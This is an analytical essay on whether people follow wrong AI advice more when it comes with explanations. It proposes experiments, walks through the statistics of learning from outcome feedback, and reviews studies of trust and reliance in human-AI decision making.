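To tell a bias from a reasonable inference, researchers would need to control how well the explanations distinguish right advice from wrong advice, and find out how well participants believe they do. Most existing experiments do neither.

One design would use 40 questions with two possible answers each, with an AI that is right on 20 of them. Participants would answer first and say how sure they were, from 50% to 100%. Before the experiment, other people would read all the explanations without knowing which answers were right and sort them into convincing and unconvincing. The researchers would then choose explanations to create two conditions:

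| Condition | Convincing explanations with the 20 correct recommendations | Convincing explanations with the 20 wrong ones | Chance that convincingly explained advice is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic | 18 | 12 | 60% |
| Not diagnostic | 15 | 15 | 50% |

Participants in both conditions would see 30 convincing explanations, so only the link between convincing explanations and correct advice would differ. In the diagnostic condition, people should switch to a convincingly explained answer when they are less than 60% sure of their own. In the other condition, they never have a good reason to switch, because the advice is no more accurate than a coin toss. A third group would see the recommendations without explanations, to show how often people follow the advice without them.

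The researchers would tell half of the people in each explanation condition how many correct and wrong recommendations came with convincing explanations. They would ask the other half to estimate these numbers before starting. Participants wouldn't learn which answers were right until the end, because earlier feedback could teach them how well the explanations distinguished correct recommendations from wrong ones.

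The important result would be how people behave when the explanations aren't diagnostic. The table shows how each theory predicts they will behave compared with people who see no explanations.

| | People who don't know the numbers | People who know the numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Sound reasoning from a true belief | Follow convincing explanations no more often | No more often |
| Sound reasoning from a mistaken belief | More often | No more often |
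| Bias | More often | Still more often |

The estimates would allow a finer test for each person. Someone who expects convincing explanations to accompany 18 correct and 12 wrong recommendations, and who switches only when less than 60% sure of their own answer, is reasoning well from a mistaken belief. But if they expect 15 of each, switching because an explanation sounds good is an error that their beliefs about the explanations can't justify.

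People who know the numbers might still not see what follows from them. Chan's participants had all the facts they needed but valued the explanation correctly only after the walk-through. In Lai and Tan's experiment, telling workers that the AI was about 50% accurate made them follow it more often. Some participants should therefore also get a short walk-through explaining that half of the 30 convincing explanations support wrong answers. If this removes the extra reliance on the AI, the problem was working out what the numbers meant, and designers could help by working this out for people.

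The researchers should also vary the bonus for a correct answer. If people stop accepting explained advice when the bonus is larger, they were probably saving effort, as Vasconcelos and colleagues argue. With 100 people in each group, each group would make 2,000 decisions about wrong advice, compared with about 800 in Bansal and colleagues' beer-review experiment. The researchers could then detect much smaller differences, if they also used enough different questions to keep a few unusually persuasive explanations from determining the result.

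## Whether feedback on outcomes weakens the effect

Outcome feedback means telling people after a decision whether the answer was correct. If people follow explained advice because they take an explanation as a sign that the answer is right, they should follow it less once they have seen enough explained answers turn out wrong. This is plausible, but people might need to see far more mistakes than they do in an experiment or in some jobs.

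### What people could learn from feedback

Feedback could show people how often the AI is right and whether its explanations look any different when it is wrong. The competence-cue account mainly concerns the second, because people who treat every explanation as a good sign need to learn that wrong answers come with good explanations too.

Knowing the AI's overall accuracy can change behaviour in surprising ways. The person in the previous section's worked example is 75% sure of their own answer and knows that convincing explanations come with 90% of correct recommendations and 60% of wrong ones. Suppose feedback shows them that the AI is right 85% of the time, not 70% as they had thought. The table shows how often they should follow wrong advice when they and the AI disagree.

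| AI's accuracy, as the person sees it | Wrong advice followed without explanations | Wrong advice followed with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0% | 60% |
| 85% | 100% | 60% |

At 70%, the person keeps their own answer unless a convincing explanation persuades them to switch. At 85%, they follow the AI unless an unconvincing explanation leads them to reject its advice. The same explanations therefore increase overreliance before the feedback and reduce it afterwards, even though the person reads them the same way.

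Feedback can also make people follow more wrong advice, if it shows them that the AI is better than they thought. A fall in overreliance after feedback would therefore not show that explanations had lost their influence. To test that, researchers have to check whether feedback shrinks the difference in overreliance between people who see explanations and people who don't.

### How slowly people would learn

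Suppose that an AI is right 75% of the time and a person gets feedback on 20 decisions. The standard error of their estimate of its accuracy is

√(0.75 × 0.25 / 20) ≈ 0.097

or about 10 percentage points. That is enough to tell this AI from a coin toss, but not from one that is right 85% of the time.

The person will have seen only about five wrong answers to judge the explanations by. If convincing explanations come with 60% of wrong answers, the standard error of that share is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 5), or about 22 points. The share for correct answers is easier to estimate because there are about 15 of them. The true gap between the two shares is 30 points, but the standard error of the estimated gap is about 23, so the person can't reliably tell whether there is a gap. About a third of people would see a convincing explanation with at least four of the five wrong answers, and could reasonably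 conclude that the explanations don't help them spot wrong answers.

The gap reaches twice its standard error only after about 48 decisions, and this generously assumes that people remember every explanation and already know what to look for. Someone who doesn't know which feature of an explanation matters might consider its length, its tone, the number of facts or many other things. Suppose there are ten unrelated features, each present in half of all explanations whether the answer is right or wrong. There is a 48% chance that at least one of them is present in the explanations for all five wrong answers or absent from all five, so a person looking for a warning sign could easily find a meaningless one.

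A better AI makes this harder. The table shows how many mistakes a person can expect to see.

| AI's accuracy | Wrong answers expected in 20 decisions | Chance of seeing none in 20 | Decisions needed to see 20 wrong answers, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 | almost zero | 40 |
| 75% | 5 | 0.3% | 80 |
| 90% | 2 | 12% | 200 |
| 98% | 0.4 | 67% | 1,000 |

Experiments often make AI mistakes more common than they would be in real use. Matschak and colleagues' car-price AI, for example, was right about 98% of the time before they altered it. With the unaltered AI, two thirds of users would see no mistake in their first 20 decisions. They would correctly conclude that the AI is very accurate but learn nothing about what its explanations look like when it is wrong.

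### Experiments that gave feedback and experiments that didn't

Bansal and colleagues gave workers feedback after every review and showed them their accuracy in a panel on the screen. The procedure for the law school questions was very similar. Marusich and colleagues gave participants six practice cases, then 20 more with feedback after each. By the last case, a participant had typically seen about seven wrong predictions.

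| Experiment | Feedback | Effect of explanations when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Bansal and colleagues, beer reviews | After every review | More wrong advice followed |
| Bansal and colleagues, book reviews | After every review | Less wrong advice followed |
| Bansal and colleagues, law school questions | After every question | Lower accuracy |
| Marusich and colleagues | After every case | More wrong advice followed (exploratory) |
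| Schemmer and colleagues, hotel reviews | Two practice reviews only | No measurable change |
| Matschak and colleagues | None | No measurable change |
| Vasconcelos and colleagues, written paths | None in the main task | No measurable change |

People who get feedback after every decision can still follow wrong advice because of its explanation. Taken at face value, the table even suggests that feedback causes the problem, since explanations raised acceptance of wrong advice only where people got feedback.

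The pattern in the table doesn't show whether feedback weakens the effect, because the experiments differ in many other ways. Bansal and colleagues showed the advice from the start, while Schemmer and colleagues and Matschak and colleagues asked for an answer first, which may protect people from wrong advice. The AI was right about 84% of the time on the beer reviews and 50% of the time on the cars. The explanations ranged from highlighted words to written arguments and directions through a maze. The experiments also varied in size, so some could have missed an effect that others could detect. Any of these differences could produce the pattern, and researchers could rule them out only by assigning feedback at random within one experiment.

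The best evidence that feedback sometimes works comes from the book reviews, if Bansal and colleagues are right that workers learned from the AI's obvious mistakes. But workers on the beer reviews got the same feedback on the same number of mistakes, and explanations still made them follow wrong labels more often. People may learn from feedback only when they can see for themselves why the AI was wrong.

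Researchers could test whether people learn during these experiments by checking whether the effect of explanations shrinks over the session. This is difficult with the data from Bansal and colleagues because everyone in a task saw the cases in the same order. If highlights misled workers less on the AI's last four mistakes than on its first four, the workers might have learned something, or the highlights on the last four reviews might have been less persuasive.

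Marusich and colleagues drew each participant's 20 cases at random from a set of 46, so the AI was much more accurate for some people than for others. Their main analyses average over all 20 cases. A further analysis could test whether people who saw many mistakes early followed the AI less afterwards, and whether a written rationale weakened that reaction.

### Repeated legal judgements

In *Understanding Trust and Reliance Development in AI Advice*, Kahr, Rooks and colleagues (2024) studied how reliance changes with use. They asked people to estimate the jail time in 20 criminal cases, first alone and then with an AI's advice. They randomly assigned people to an AI with high or low accuracy, and to explanations that were either abstract or written as a human might put them.

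People trusted and relied on the accurate AI significantly more. Reliance didn't decline over the 20 cases, and trust in the accurate AI rose. Human-like explanations increased reliance only when the AI was accurate, and a replication gave comparable results. *It Seems Smart, but It Acts Stupid* (2023), an earlier paper by the same team on the same task, also found that human-like explanations raised trust only in the accurate AI.

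Kahr and colleagues' result is the closest evidence that an AI's mistakes can cancel the appeal of a persuasive explanation. If people took human-like text as a sign of competence whatever the AI's record, it should have raised reliance on the inaccurate AI too. But everyone saw some kind of explanation, so the study measured the effect of its style, not its presence. Greater reliance on an accurate AI can also include more acceptance of its mistakes. Because the study did not vary feedback, we can't tell from this result what feedback contributes.

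Kahr and colleagues also found that people's trust in earlier cases predicted their trust and reliance in later ones. This suggests that first impressions matter a great deal, and they depend partly on luck. If an AI is right 75% of the time, about one person in four will see it get the first five cases right, and about one in ten will see it get at least three of them wrong.

### Early and late mistakes

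*The Trust Recovery Journey* (Kahr, Rooks and colleagues, 2024) tested whether the timing of an AI's mistakes matters, using 208 people who judged 14 legal cases before and after seeing the AI's advice. Trust fell after both early and late mistakes and soon recovered. Reliance fell significantly only after early mistakes, and it also recovered. Kahr and colleagues think that people who have seen a system do well become more tolerant of an occasional mistake.

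A careful learner would behave similarly. Suppose someone starts out as confident in an AI as if they had already seen it get three of four answers right. If it then gets two answers right and the next one wrong, the mistake lowers their estimate of its accuracy from 83% to 71%. If it instead gets 11 right before its first mistake, the mistake lowers their estimate only from 93% to 88%. A late mistake changes the estimate less because it comes after a longer record, so people who react less to it are not necessarily complacent.

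A reasonable estimate of the AI's overall accuracy does little to help people spot its next mistake. After 11 correct answers and one wrong one, a person has good grounds to trust the AI but has seen only one explanation for a wrong answer. If that explanation was convincing, they should become warier of convincing explanations, but they may put the mistake down to bad luck and learn nothing about explanations. The experiment by Kahr and colleagues can't show which of these people do, because it didn't compare people with and without explanations.

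Kahr's dissertation, *The Dynamics of Trust and Reliance in Human-AI Interactions* (2025), studies longer use of AI. In one experiment, people planned deliveries with an AI in four sessions over two weeks while its performance changed. Kahr also interviewed logistics professionals who had worked with an AI planning tool for several years. The dissertation concludes that early experiences can set people's habits and lead to temporary overreliance or underreliance. It also finds that people became more tolerant of an AI's mistakes as they got used to it, so long use doesn't necessarily make people check more. It warns that this tolerance may not always be appropriate.

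### When people don't learn the answer

Without feedback, people have to judge an AI in some other way. In three randomized experiments, reported in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, Lu and Yin found that people's reliance on the AI depended significantly on how often it agreed with them on the cases they felt sure about.

This is a sensible rule if their confidence is justified. The table shows how often a person and an AI agree when there are two possible answers and they make mistakes independently.

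| AI's accuracy | Agreement on cases where the person is right 95% of the time | Agreement on cases where the person is right 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 72.5% | 55% |
| 90% | 86% | 58% |

A more accurate AI agrees with people noticeably more often on easier cases, but on harder ones people can learn almost nothing about the AI from whether it agrees with them. The harder cases are where people most need advice, and an AI that does well on easy cases may do badly on them. Agreement also misleads people when they and the AI make the same mistakes, because each shared mistake looks like proof that the AI is good.

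Someone persuaded by an AI's explanation may remember the case as one where they and the AI agreed, and so trust the AI more next time. Feedback would break this cycle by showing that some of the answers they accepted were wrong. This is a conjecture, since Lu and Yin's finding is about agreement, not explanations.

People can sometimes detect an AI's errors without feedback if they know enough about the subject. Von Felten and colleagues had 46 people diagnose imaginary patients with a cold, influenza or dengue fever, with help from two AI models. They trained one model on equal numbers of the three diseases and the other mostly on dengue cases. Each person saw 60 cases per model, and each model was right on exactly half. Participants knew that dengue was very rare in Europe. The procedure never showed them the correct diagnosis, and the models gave no explanations.

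| | Balanced model | Model trained mostly on dengue |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to correct advice after a wrong first answer | 55% | 12% |
| Kept a correct first answer against wrong advice | 58% | 75% |

Participants relied on the two models very differently, although both were equally accurate on the cases participants saw. They seem to have noticed that one model diagnosed dengue too often. Their suspicion helped them resist that model's mistakes, but it also led them to reject most of its correct advice.

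The skewed model also influenced participants' first answers, which they gave before seeing its advice on each case, though they may not have noticed. Over the 60 cases, they chose dengue more and more often in these answers. With the balanced model, they chose it less often over time. This analysis was exploratory, because von Felten and colleagues added the effect of time after registering their plan. If the result holds up, people who never learn the right answer may treat the AI's answers as a substitute for it. Their own judgement would then drift towards the AI's, leaving them less able to notice when an explanation is wrong.

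### Late, partial and outdated feedback

In many jobs, people don't know whether a decision was right until long after they make it. A doctor who accepts an AI's advice that a mole is harmless may find out months later that it was a melanoma. To learn anything about the AI's explanations from this, the doctor would have to remember the explanation for that mole and compare it with the explanations for hundreds of moles that were harmless.

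Sometimes people get feedback on only one kind of decision. Suppose an AI assesses 100 loan applicants. It advises a loan officer to reject 30, of whom 10 would have repaid, and to accept 70, of whom seven won't repay. An officer who always follows the advice eventually sees seven mistakes in 70 loans but never sees the 10 wrong rejections, and so concludes that the AI is right 90% of the time. It is actually right 83% of the time overall, and only 67% of the time when it recommends rejection.

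The same thing happens when people screen proposals. A competition doesn't usually find out how a rejected project would have done, so its evaluators would get no feedback on recommendations to reject. Those were the recommendations that rationales made most persuasive in Lane and colleagues' experiment.

Feedback can also become out of date. He, Bharos and Gadiraju point out in *Debugging as an Intervention to Facilitate Appropriate Reliance on AI Systems* that it is hard to judge whether a single piece of advice is trustworthy, especially without feedback on the AI's performance. But a model's performance on one kind of data is an unreliable guide to its performance on another. A nurse who learns in one hospital that an AI's explanations are reliable could be misled by them in another hospital with different patients.

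### The missing experiment

In one set of prediction tasks, feedback on how the AI's decisions turned out affected people's trust and performance more than making the AI easier to interpret did. This suggests that feedback matters, but explanations could still persuade people to accept the AI's mistakes even if they trust it more and predict better.

To test the hypothesis directly, researchers would assign both explanations and feedback at random, which makes four groups, and measure how often each group follows wrong advice. The important figure is

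change in the effect = (wrong advice followed with explanations − without, among people with feedback) − (the same difference among people without feedback)

The invented results below show why all four groups are necessary.

| | Wrong advice followed without explanations | Wrong advice followed with explanations | Effect of explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 50% | 60% | +10 points |
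| Feedback, if people only become warier of the AI | 40% | 50% | +10 points |
| Feedback, if people learn to discount explanations | 40% | 42% | +2 points |

In both versions, people who get feedback follow wrong advice less often, but explanations lose most of their influence only in the last row. If an experiment gave everyone explanations, the rate of following wrong advice would fall from 60% to 50% in one case and from 60% to 42% in the other, and researchers couldn't tell what had caused either fall.

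No published study appears to make this comparison and report separate rates for correct and wrong advice. One reason may be the number of people it would need. Suppose that explanations raise acceptance of wrong advice by 10 points and feedback halves this. Researchers would need about 3,100 decisions about wrong advice in each group to have a good chance of detecting the five-point change. If each person saw eight mistakes, as with the beer reviews, that would take almost 400 people per group, or nearly 1,600 in all. It would take more if some people are much readier to follow advice than others.

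The experiment would also have to last long enough for people to learn. With the 40 questions proposed in the previous section, each person would see 20 mistakes. In the diagnostic condition, a person with a perfect memory would have fairly good evidence by the end that convincing explanations come more often with correct answers. The researchers should randomize the question order for each person to separate learning from the difficulty of particular questions. They could then finish with a set of questions without feedback to test whether people keep using what they learned.
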